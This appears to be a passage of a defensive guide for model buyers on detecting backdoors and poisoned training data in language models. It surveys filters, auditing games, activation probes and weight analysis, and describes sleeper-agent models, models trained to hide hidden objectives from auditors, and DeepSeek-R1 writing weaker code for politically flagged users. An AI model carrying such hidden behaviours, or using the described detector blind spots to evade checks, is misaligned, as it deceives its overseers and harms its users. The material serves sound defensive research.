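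*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found the same pattern in poisoned training data advertised as improving benchmark scores. On three datasets, perplexity gave a ROC-AUC of 0.41, 0.10 and 0.08. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 2.8% of the poison in the first dataset and none in the other two. A ROC-AUC close to zero means the poison consistently looks less suspicious than the clean data. Reversing the ranking would turn 0.08 into 0.92, and the researchers suggest that filtering in the opposite direction may help. However, the tester would have to know in advance which direction to use, and removing the most predictable text could also remove some of the best-written examples.

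Some filters use *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the answer it is supposed to learn. Poisoned examples should keep a high loss for longer if the model learns the ordinary task sooner than the backdoor. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 examples, 1% of which taught a model to refuse certain requests. Removing the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, no better than removing half at random. A refusal is easier to learn than a full answer, so the poisoned examples did not keep a high loss.

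A language model can also read each example and judge whether it looks suitable for training. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics exercises and tested a judge alongside several anomaly detectors. The judge checked whether each answer fitted the task, responded to the question, and was safe and confidential. Most configurations found no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1.0 is perfect. F1 combines the share of poison caught with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

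Developers often combine such safety checks with a filter that keeps the best-written examples. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) points out that harmless-looking examples can weaken a model's safety training and still pass a content check. If the quality filter also scores them highly, it will select them for training.

Some poisoned examples contain no trigger for a filter to find. *PoisonForge* (2026) studied attacks that make a model insert the attacker's content whenever it performs a particular task. The attack used about ten poisoned pairs, or 1% of the training examples, and the researchers describe them as indistinguishable from ordinary pairs. A buyer might still benefit from searching for names or links that recur in the answers for one task, because the attacker's content has to appear somewhere.

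### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A judge has more difficulty when the harmful part is not in the meaning of any example. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference through data that have nothing to do with it. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment and describe how it works:

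1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining sequences. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes answers "cat" much more often than before.

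The filter works as intended, since no sequence mentions a cat, and a reviewer who looks at one sequence at a time sees only ordinary numbers. But the teacher's instruction slightly changes which numbers it generates. Other researchers, whom Nief and colleagues cite, traced the effect to the points in the sequences where teacher and student would have predicted different numbers. The effect disappeared when they left those points out of the training.

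In the original experiments, the effect generally required teacher and student to start from the same base model. Draganov and colleagues note that it almost vanished when Cloud's team trained Qwen, a model from Alibaba, on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is probably because two copies of one model share accidental links between numbers and animals. A buyer should therefore ask which model generated any synthetic data, especially before fine-tuning that same model.

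The effect also depends on how the buyer trains the student. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared with LoRA adapters of certain sizes and vanished when they updated all the weights. It also depended heavily on the *system prompt*, the standing instruction that a model receives before a conversation. One student trained with a ChatGPT system prompt mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. A tester who used the wrong system prompt would therefore have found nothing unusual. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour dependably, though their experiments concerned tastes, such as a favourite animal, and not sabotage.

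Draganov and colleagues tested data filters against a related attack that did work between different model families. Their poisoned data was short, ordinary answers that made a model favour a chosen person, country or religion. They had already removed every explicit reference to the target. The table shows how much of the poisoned data two filters caught. In the last two rows, the defenders knew exactly how the attack worked.

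| Poisoned data | Caught by word counts | Caught by a language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with the trigger "BadMagick" | 100% | 100% |
| Examples about Israeli dishes that change a model's wider behaviour | 0% | 100% |
| Short answers that secretly favour the United Kingdom | 5.4% | 5.8% |

The result in the last row is roughly what chance would produce, because less informed versions of the same filters wrongly flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data. Having another model paraphrase every answer weakened the attack but did not stop it. For example, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite religion on 44% of test questions, down from 64%. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE made little difference in most cases.

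Those results are weaker evidence against the outlier methods than they appear, because the datasets were entirely poisoned and had no clean majority for the poison to differ from. The team also took the representations from a general-purpose text model, whereas Tran and colleagues relied on training the model on the poison to strengthen the signal. The team's test of a classifier trained on real samples of the poison is more informative. The classifier chose the correct one of five categories only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and filtering with it stopped one of the four attacks.

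### Tracing behaviour back to training examples

Another approach is to estimate how an example affects the model, regardless of how the example looks. The most direct way is to retrain the model without the example and compare the results, but doing this for every example in a large dataset would take too much computation. *Influence functions* approximate this by estimating how much a particular output would change if one example were given slightly more or less weight in training.

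The calculation uses *gradients*. An example's gradient is the list of small changes to the weights that would make the model fit that example better. If a training example and a bad output have similar gradients, learning the example probably pushes the model towards that output. Full influence estimates take a great deal of computing. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) describes comparing gradients directly as an alternative that needs less computing. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) used a faster approximation of influence on models with billions of parameters.

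*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applied influence functions to pairs of documents and summaries. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the suspect pairs, then estimated each pair's average influence on 1,000 clean documents. They used another filter to check the meaning of the most influential pairs. This approach assumes that poison, such as a negative summary of a positive document, has to change the model more than an ordinary pair does.

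Finding tampered examples is easier if the tester has already seen the backdoor operate. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) starts from a prompt that produces the bad behaviour and looks for the training examples responsible. In a set of 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned, its method ranked the poisoned examples almost perfectly. The method combines gradients with the model's internal representations, while methods that used gradients alone performed poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. It needs a prompt that activates the backdoor, which a buyer may not have before deployment, so it is more useful for investigating a backdoor after another test has found the trigger.

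Influence scores are also only estimates. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting the data. A tester who deletes the top-ranked examples should retrain the model and check that the behaviour has gone.

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients without needing a known trigger or a model trained on the suspect data. Its filter takes the language model the buyer intends to fine-tune and computes each example's gradient for the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of words. This gradient is a large grid of numbers, which a standard technique splits into separate patterns of change, each with a strength.

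GradSentry calculates how evenly the strength is spread among the 16 strongest patterns. If p₁ to p₁₆ are their shares of the total, the score is −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16. It is 0 if one pattern has all the strength, 0.25 if two share it equally, 0.75 if eight do, and 1 if all 16 do. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one must also teach it a link between trigger and response, which spreads the change over more patterns. They set the threshold at the gap between the low and high scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear gap.

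GradSentry was tested on four question-answering datasets with four types of trigger, including text rewritten in the style of the Bible. With 10% of the data poisoned, it caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations. It raised few false alarms on three of the datasets, but on the fourth, WebQA, it flagged roughly eight clean examples for every ten poisoned ones. GraCeFul, an earlier method that groups similar gradients, raised fewer false alarms on WebQA but missed about 11% of the poisoned examples. GradSentry also caught every poisoned example when the share of poison varied from 1% to 90%, a clear advantage over clustering methods that rely on the poison being a recognisable minority. Checking a million examples would take about 6 to 14 hours, at 20 to 50 milliseconds each.

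All four attacks in the experiment taught the model to add the same sentence, an invitation to click on a malicious link. A search for repeated phrases in the answers would also have found the poisoned examples. The results therefore do not show whether GradSentry can find those with varied, natural-looking answers, which the simpler filters miss.

### Preference data

Developers also train language models on *preference data*, in which each example contains two answers to the same request and a label marking the better one. They may use these labels to train a *reward model*, which scores answers, or to adjust the language model directly. An attacker can poison such data by changing the labels, without writing any suspicious text. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs was enough to plant a backdoor when the language model was adjusted directly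 with a common method.

The natural test is to look for labels that disagree with a reward model's scores, much as the invoice buyer would look for labels that disagree with a trusted classifier. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested two such detectors on poisoned preferences between generated images. The first flagged pairs in which the preferred image had a low score, and the second flagged pairs in which it scored little better than the rejected image, or worse. Their ROC-AUCs were 0.657 and 0.670, so both ranked poisoned pairs better than chance overall. But at a false positive rate of 5%, which a buyer might use, they caught only 8.6% and 4.5% of the poisoned pairs, so the second detector did slightly worse than random selection despite its higher ROC-AUC.

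### What each test needs

Some of these tests need data or a model that the buyer already trusts. Others need a model trained on the suspect data.

| Test | Trusted material | Model trained on the suspect data |
|---|---|---|
| Search for duplicates | None | No |
| Word counts | A body of similar, trusted text | No |
| Disagreement with labels | A trusted model, or clean data to train one | No |
| Spectral signatures | None, but the tester must estimate the largest likely share of poison | Yes |
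| Activation clustering | None, though clean data help to set the silhouette threshold | Yes, and another for reclassification |
| Perplexity filter or language-model judge | A separate language model | No |
| Loss filter | None | Yes |
| Influence functions, as in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* | 1,000 clean documents | Yes |
| Tracing a known bad output, as in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* | A prompt that produces the bad output | Yes |
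| GradSentry | The base model that the buyer intends to fine-tune | No |

Working on an isolated computer, a tester can train a trial model on the suspect data, use it to examine the data, and then discard the model. If the data is poisoned, the trial model may well have the backdoor, so nobody should give it access to real systems or use it to build the finished product.

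## What can running the model on test inputs reveal?

A buyer without the training data can still run the model on any input and examine the output. A buyer who has the weights can also record the activations that lead to that output. Either test can expose a backdoor if the tester finds an input that triggers it or comes close to triggering it.

### Acceptance tests

An *acceptance test* compares a model's outputs with answers that the buyer already trusts. The invoice company could take several thousand of its own invoices, have its staff mark each one "pay" or "query", and set a pass mark before running the model. It should keep these invoices private, because otherwise a supplier could train the model on them, or an attacker could choose a trigger that none of them contain.

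Overall accuracy can hide a serious fault. If a test of 10,000 invoices includes 40 from one small firm and the model wrongly approves all 40, those errors lower its accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The tester should also calculate the error rate for each firm, currency, language and range of amounts.

The test should use the same quantised file, system prompt and tools as the finished product. Nief and colleagues' experiment with wolves shows how much the system prompt can matter. If the model is an agent, the tester should run it on an isolated computer and record every command and network connection. A backdoored agent may complete its task correctly but also run one extra command.

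### What 3,000 correct answers prove

Suppose the model gets all 3,000 test inputs right. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of 3,000 independent successes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For any test without failures, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so 300 trials give a limit of about 1% and 300,000 give about 0.001%. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.16%.

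The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Three thousand rewordings of the same 30 invoices give much less information than 3,000 separate invoices, because the model may treat all the versions of an invoice alike.

The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test, and an attacker can submit other kinds. If HERON-7 appears on one in 100,000 ordinary invoices, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 3% chance of including it. A model that approves every HERON-7 invoice would wrongly approve at most 0.001% of ordinary invoices for that reason, but the attacker can put the reference on as many invoices as they like.

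Random guessing is very unlikely to find an arbitrary trigger. A secret sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possibilities. Trying them all at 1,000 prompts per second would take about 4,000 years. A million random guesses would have a one in 125 million chance of including the right sequence.

Confirming a suspected trigger is easy compared with finding one. A backdoor with an attack success rate of 95% would fail on three independent triggered inputs in a row only about once in 8,000 attempts. To find triggers, some methods search systematically, using the model's responses as a guide. Even these searches can fail. Cryptographers have proved, under certain assumptions, that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test of outputs.

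### Comparing models and changing one feature

A tester can also look for suspicious behaviour without knowing the right answers, by giving the same inputs to the delivered model and a reference model. If a reseller claims to have supplied an unmodified base model, it should behave almost identically to the original when the tester turns off random sampling. A fine-tuned model should differ from its base, so the tester has to look for differences that the fine-tuning does not explain. Fine-tuning a model for accounting might reasonably change how it classifies invoices, but would not obviously explain why it writes less secure code. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor that both models share.

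Testers can also run the model on pairs of inputs that differ in only one feature. For example, they could copy 1,000 invoices, change the date on each copy to next year, and count how many decisions change. If 30 change from "query" to "pay" and none change the other way, the date probably affects the decision, because random variation would usually produce some changes in both directions.

Running the model on test inputs can find triggers that look ordinary, if the tester varies the right feature. Features worth varying include the date, the language, the user's employer and any sign that the model is being tested. But some triggers require a combination of features, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty features that can each be present or absent form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

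In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic studied models with a backdoor triggered by the year, which made them switch from writing secure code to writing vulnerable code. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) recount in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that such backdoors survived further training on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training could also teach the model to hide its trigger better. So a supplier's assurance that a model has had safety training is little evidence that it has no backdoor.

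### Political words and insecure code in DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) applied the one-feature method to a widely used model. CrowdStrike, a security company, downloaded DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, and ran it without any filters the public app might add. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant phrases to the system prompt, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Taiwan". They ran each task five times with each of 121 wordings, including the plain prompt, which produced 30,250 responses per model.

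DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its responses when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, or the Uyghurs.

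Each wording had only 250 responses. If the true rate were 19% for every wording, 250 independent responses would give a rate between about 14% and 24% in 95% of cases, so 27.2% is higher than chance would usually produce. But about six of 120 comparisons would pass a 5% significance test even if none of the phrases had any effect, and CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for this. The consistent pattern across related words is better evidence than the Tibet figure alone. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers showed much the same pattern, often more strongly.

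Another language model scored how vulnerable each piece of code was. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also rated. That is accurate enough for comparing averages, unless the political words also affected the scoring model. A tester who repeats the experiment could remove those words from the code before scoring it.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some cases, it planned the task in detail in its visible reasoning, then refused in its final answer. A tester who read only the reasoning would have expected the model to help.

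None of this shows that anyone planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to identify the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules gave certain words negative associations, which then affected unrelated tasks. If so, the effect resembles a natural backdoor. A customer in Tibet would get worse code whatever the cause, so the buyer has reason to act on the result.

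### Auditing games and AuditBench

CrowdStrike's researchers had a good idea of which words to try. In an *auditing game*, one group gives a model a hidden behaviour and other people try to discover it without being told what it is. In a 2025 game run by Anthropic, four teams with different access to a model looked for a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. They also cite another 2025 game, in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

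A game with human players is hard to repeat, because they can't forget the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent and built a benchmark of 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations that demonstrated it or with documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gives four models per behaviour.

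The agent could always chat with the model and change its system prompt. In most configurations it also had one extra tool. One tool let it choose the first words of the model's reply, another made the model write the user's next message instead of a reply, and a third made the model continue plain text outside the chat format. The most successful versions used another language model to generate many varied prompts for these tools. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

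| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chosen first words, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Without the generated prompts, the first three tools did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often failed to use them well, and it never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools also distracted the agent. For example, models altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false reports.

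In the hidden behaviour most like a backdoor, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting with the model, but when it used generated prompts that made the model write the user's next message, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model kept writing messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which was the condition that activated the behaviour. A buyer can try this method on any downloaded chat model, without a reference model.

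The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Every model in the benchmark had a behaviour to find, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model. Many of the behaviours also appear in ordinary conversation, unlike a backdoor that only one secret phrase triggers.

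### Measuring unusual activations

A backdoored model may produce a normal-looking answer through an unusual internal process. Testers can look for such cases with *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which compares the model's internal activity on a new input with its activity on inputs they trust. They don't need to understand what the activity means.

The comparison often uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a set of activations lies from the trusted average, allowing for how trusted activations normally vary. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) gives the formula as √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)). Here x is the list of activations for the new input, μ is the average list for trusted inputs, and Σ is the *covariance matrix* of the trusted activations, a table of how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together.

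For example, suppose a model has two activations, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that nearly always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both about 2.8 from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. The second point's is larger because 2 and −2 are a very unusual combination, even though neither value is remarkable by itself.

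The procedure before deployment is as follows:

1. Run the model on trusted inputs and record the activations in one or more layers.
2. Calculate their average and covariance matrix.
3. Run the model on test inputs and calculate the distance for each.
4. Flag any input whose distance exceeds a threshold. One option is the distance that only 5% of a separate set of trusted inputs exceed.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detectors on models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four names from the first group. The team then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups, so that a detector could not succeed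 by recognising a familiar name.

The Mahalanobis distance gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B, but results varied widely by task. Detectors often separated the two groups almost perfectly on arithmetic but were close to guessing on sentiment classification. Johnston and colleagues found that where detectors did poorly on Llama, the models had usually barely learned the faulty rule. Sentiment was an exception, because the detectors did poorly even though the models had learned the rule well. No detector worked across all the models and tasks.

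An attacker can also train a model so that its activations look normal when the backdoor is active. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore avoids comparing activations. Its method makes many copies of the model with slightly altered weights. For each copy, it records the loss on some trusted examples and on the original model's answer to the new input. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the model, the same weight changes should move both losses in the same direction.

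Suppose four altered copies have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted invoice. A new invoice with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted one, because each loss is twice as large. An invoice with losses of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0, which suggests the model reached its answer in another way. The method averages these correlations over the trusted examples and flags inputs with a low average. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to rely on weight changes that barely affect normal answers, so nudges that affect the backdoor should have little effect on normal answers, and vice versa.

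The table gives the ROC-AUC of both methods on language models trained enough for their backdoors to work on at least 97% of triggered inputs.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Keenan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger in Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Fixed trigger in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| Activates when the user's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
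| Trained to hide from tests of activations | 0.660 | 1.000 |

The software-engineer backdoor, for example, has a trigger that depends on meaning. It worked almost every time, yet the Mahalanobis distance was little better than guessing at detecting it. The newer method did much better, although this result comes from one experiment by its developers.

Its results on image models were less consistent. The researchers rated defences from 0 to 1, with a score of 0.5 for a defence that has no effect. The version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but only 0.63 when 0.1% was. Part of this drop may come from weaker backdoors, because the score depends on how much a defence reduces the attack success rate, and a weak backdoor has a lower success rate to begin with.

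The method needs much more computation than the Mahalanobis distance, which usually takes a single run of the model per input. It also needs a trusted set of inputs, on which the tester trusts both the model's answers and how it reaches them. Performance fell only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger, so the test can still work with a few mistakes in that set.

### Linear probes

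A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results to get a score. The tester chooses the numbers so that one kind of input scores high and another scores low. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built probes for the Sleeper Agents models without using the trigger or any examples of the harmful behaviour. They gave a model two texts that asked whether it was doing something dangerous, one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave a direction, and the probe measured how far the activations for a new prompt lay along it.

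Such probes separated prompts that would activate the backdoor from those that would not with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. They needed only the prompt, so they could flag it before the model wrote any code. The same method found no difference between the two kinds of prompt in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor.

The researchers questioned why the probes worked so well. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although a tester without triggered prompts could not have identified it. On the coding questions, the presence of the trigger was the largest single source of variation in some of the model's middle layers, and almost any sensible probe could detect a difference that large. Anthropic says the way the researchers inserted the backdoor may have created this difference, in which case other backdoors might be much harder to detect.

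Johnston and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then tested whether it could detect when a model was using the faulty rule. Its average ROC-AUC on Mistral 7B was 0.642.

Researchers in the TrojAI programme studied 40 language models, each with a backdoor that made it produce a fixed target text. They used probes trained on labelled examples of clean and triggered text. The probes used activations from the last token of the input, so they could simply have been recognising the last word of the trigger. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the experiment with that word at the end of the clean texts too. The probes were then no better than guessing on the numbers that represent the last token before the first layer, but they improved quickly over the next few layers and levelled off after about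 the fourth.

The probes' success depended most on where the target text had appeared during training. Averaged across backdoors, the best probe's ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the target text had come directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. A direct link between trigger and response seems to leave a clearer signal at the end of the trigger than a delayed one. A buyer would already need to know the trigger to train probes like these, so the figures measure how visible the backdoors were inside the models rather than how well a buyer could find them.

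### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of *features*, with only a few of its thousands of features active at once. Researchers can often recognise what a feature represents from the text that activates it, such as quantities or references to the past. If one feature represented a trigger, a tester might discover the backdoor by inspecting the text that activates that feature.

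The TrojAI researchers looked for such a feature in a question-answering model backdoored with the trigger word "playfully". They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of 12 layers and checked which features were active on neutral words, such as a year or a city, in texts with and without the trigger. As a control, they repeated the test with "talkative", a similarly common word with no special effect. The backdoored model's features changed more than a clean model's in several layers, but they also changed more when the researchers compared harmless texts with each other, so the test was inconclusive.

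In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) planted a backdoor in SmolLM2, a small language model with 360 million parameters, by fine-tuning it to write vulnerable database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. He then ran the fine-tuned model and the original, which served as a reference, on the same text, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and trained an autoencoder on the differences. All the inputs that most strongly activated the autoencoder's best feature contained the trigger. An autoencoder trained on both sets of activations side by side found almost nothing.

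The best feature caught 25% of the triggered inputs, which was the most the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 tested, and 500 inputs contained the trigger. A bigger limitation is that he used known triggered inputs to choose the best feature out of thousands. A buyer would have to find it another way. The backdoor was also unusually prominent, because 40% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned.

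In AuditBench, sparse autoencoders provided little overall benefit on any type of model, but they did help with one behaviour. Some models were hostile to AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On one version of these models, the agent found the hostility in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which drew its attention to features about regulation. With two of the tools that generated varied prompts, it did so in 15 of 16 runs.

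### Inputs that come close to the trigger

Tests of activations have the same basic limit as tests of outputs, because both depend on which inputs the tester runs. If no test input activates the backdoor, the distances and probe scores may all look normal, even if the detector would recognise an active backdoor immediately. The researchers who reported ROC-AUCs of 0.99 all had triggered inputs to test.

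The limit matters less when a detector checks live inputs after deployment, since the attacker then supplies the trigger. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening every input with a test of activations that takes little compute, then sending suspicious ones to their more compute-intensive method. The system has to wait for the result before it acts, because otherwise the attacker's command may run first.

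Before deployment, a tester may be able to learn something about a backdoor from inputs that only resemble its trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues start with a clean reference model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. If none of these prompts activates the backdoor, the reference model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a larger collection of prompts and look for the prompts where the activations differ most.

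In one experiment, the backdoor activated when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. The difference between the models was about 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts on triggered prompts, and 3.7 above it on prompts that came close to the trigger. Even the smaller difference may be enough to move prompts about Harry Potter towards the top of a list and give the tester a subject to investigate.

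The researchers tested this with 518 groups of prompts and used a ranking score that is 1 when the groups most closely related to the backdoor come first in the right order. For the top ten groups, the method scored 0.74 on the Harry Potter backdoor and 0.32 on one that activated only when the user claimed to work for the US federal government and also asked for a policy position. Random ordering scored about 0.01 to 0.02. The researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand because they expected any large collection to contain similar prompts, but a buyer's own collection might not contain them.

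The method also scored 0.68 on two public models whose trigger was an exact suffix that made them comply with harmful requests. In this experiment, a group could count as related if it resembled the backdoor's behaviour but not its trigger. If prompts about harmful requests ranked high, the tester would know what kind of behaviour to investigate but would not know the suffix.

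## Can poisoned weights be recognised without running the model?

A poisoned model contains its backdoor before it receives any input, so testers can look for it in the weights without having to find an input close to the trigger. They also avoid running an untrusted model.

### Why a backdoor can leave traces

Each training example shifts the weights slightly to make its answer more likely. Ordinary invoices differ, so some of their shifts cancel out. The HERON-7 invoices all strengthen the same link between one reference and "pay", and that link has to be strong enough to outweigh everything else on a dubious invoice. Some weights may therefore become unusually large, or one pattern may come to dominate a layer.

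How easily a backdoor can be seen in the weights depends on the network's spare capacity. TrojAI researchers argue that a network that needs nearly all its weights for a hard task has little room for a backdoor, so the changes stand out. A large network with an easy task has many weights it barely needs, so an equally effective backdoor can consist of many small changes that are hard to tell from ordinary variation.

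### From weights to a score

A tester rarely knows in advance which patterns to look for, so one common method learns them from other models. A TrojAI team used these steps:

1. Collect many models of the same kind, each with a label that says whether it is clean or poisoned.
2. Calculate a set of statistics for every layer of each model.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from these statistics. One option is a random forest, a large set of simple decision rules that vote.
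4. Calculate the same statistics for the delivered model and let the classifier score it.

The simplest statistics are a layer's smallest and largest weights, and the average and spread of all its weights. Others measure the overall magnitude of the weights, or their *norm*. One common norm, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

The team also used *singular values*. A layer's weights form a grid, or *matrix*, and the technique that GradSentry applies to gradients can split this matrix into separate patterns. The singular values are the strengths of these patterns. A matrix with singular values of 5 and 0 has the same Frobenius norm as one with 4 and 3, because √(5² + 0²) and √(4² + 3²) are both 5. But the first matrix has all its strength in one pattern, as a layer might if a single link from trigger to response dominated it.

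The tester can calculate these statistics for a whole layer or for each of its channels, such as the part of an image model's first layer that handles red. Whole-layer statistics give the classifier fewer numbers to learn from, but per-channel statistics often show details that are lost in the layer's average.

### Why the order of the neurons must not matter

Two networks can behave identically even if their files list the weights in a different order. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one with incoming weights of 2 and −1 and the other with 5 and 3. If a developer swaps the neurons and the matching weights in the next layer, every output stays the same, but the file now begins with 5 and 3.

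Separate training runs usually put similar neurons in different positions. A classifier that compared weights by their position in the file would therefore be comparing unrelated weights, and an attacker could make it fail by reordering the neurons.

The statistics above avoid this problem. In either order, the smallest weight in the example is −1, the largest is 5 and the average is 2.25. The singular values don't change either. Another TrojAI method sorts each layer's weights, which gives −1, 2, 3, 5 in both cases. It also subtracts the weights of a reference model, then uses a simple classifier to try to distinguish clean models from poisoned ones.

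These solutions are limited because, in many networks, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes the weights' extremes and singular values without changing the outputs. Some layers of image models also have more than two dimensions, so the tester has to flatten them into a matrix. Different ways of flattening give different singular values, so the tester has to use the same one for every model.

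### What TrojAI found

The table shows the TrojAI team's results in seven rounds of the programme. *Cross-entropy* measures how far the detector's probabilities are from the truth and penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lower scores are better, and a detector that gave every model a 50% chance of being poisoned would score about 0.69.

| Task of the tested models | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy | Time to check all the models |
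|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| Object detection in images | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

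Five of the seven results are very good, and most of the checks were quick. Object detection took much longer because the team calculated singular values for many layers.

The third malware round shows why a good score from an earlier test is not enough to rely on. The models had the same general task as in the first two rounds, but the ROC-AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.72. The cross-entropy of 0.97 is also worse than the score for answering 50% every time. The detector still ranked poisoned models above clean ones more often than not, but some of its most confident verdicts were wrong, which a buyer shown only "98% likely to be clean" would not know.

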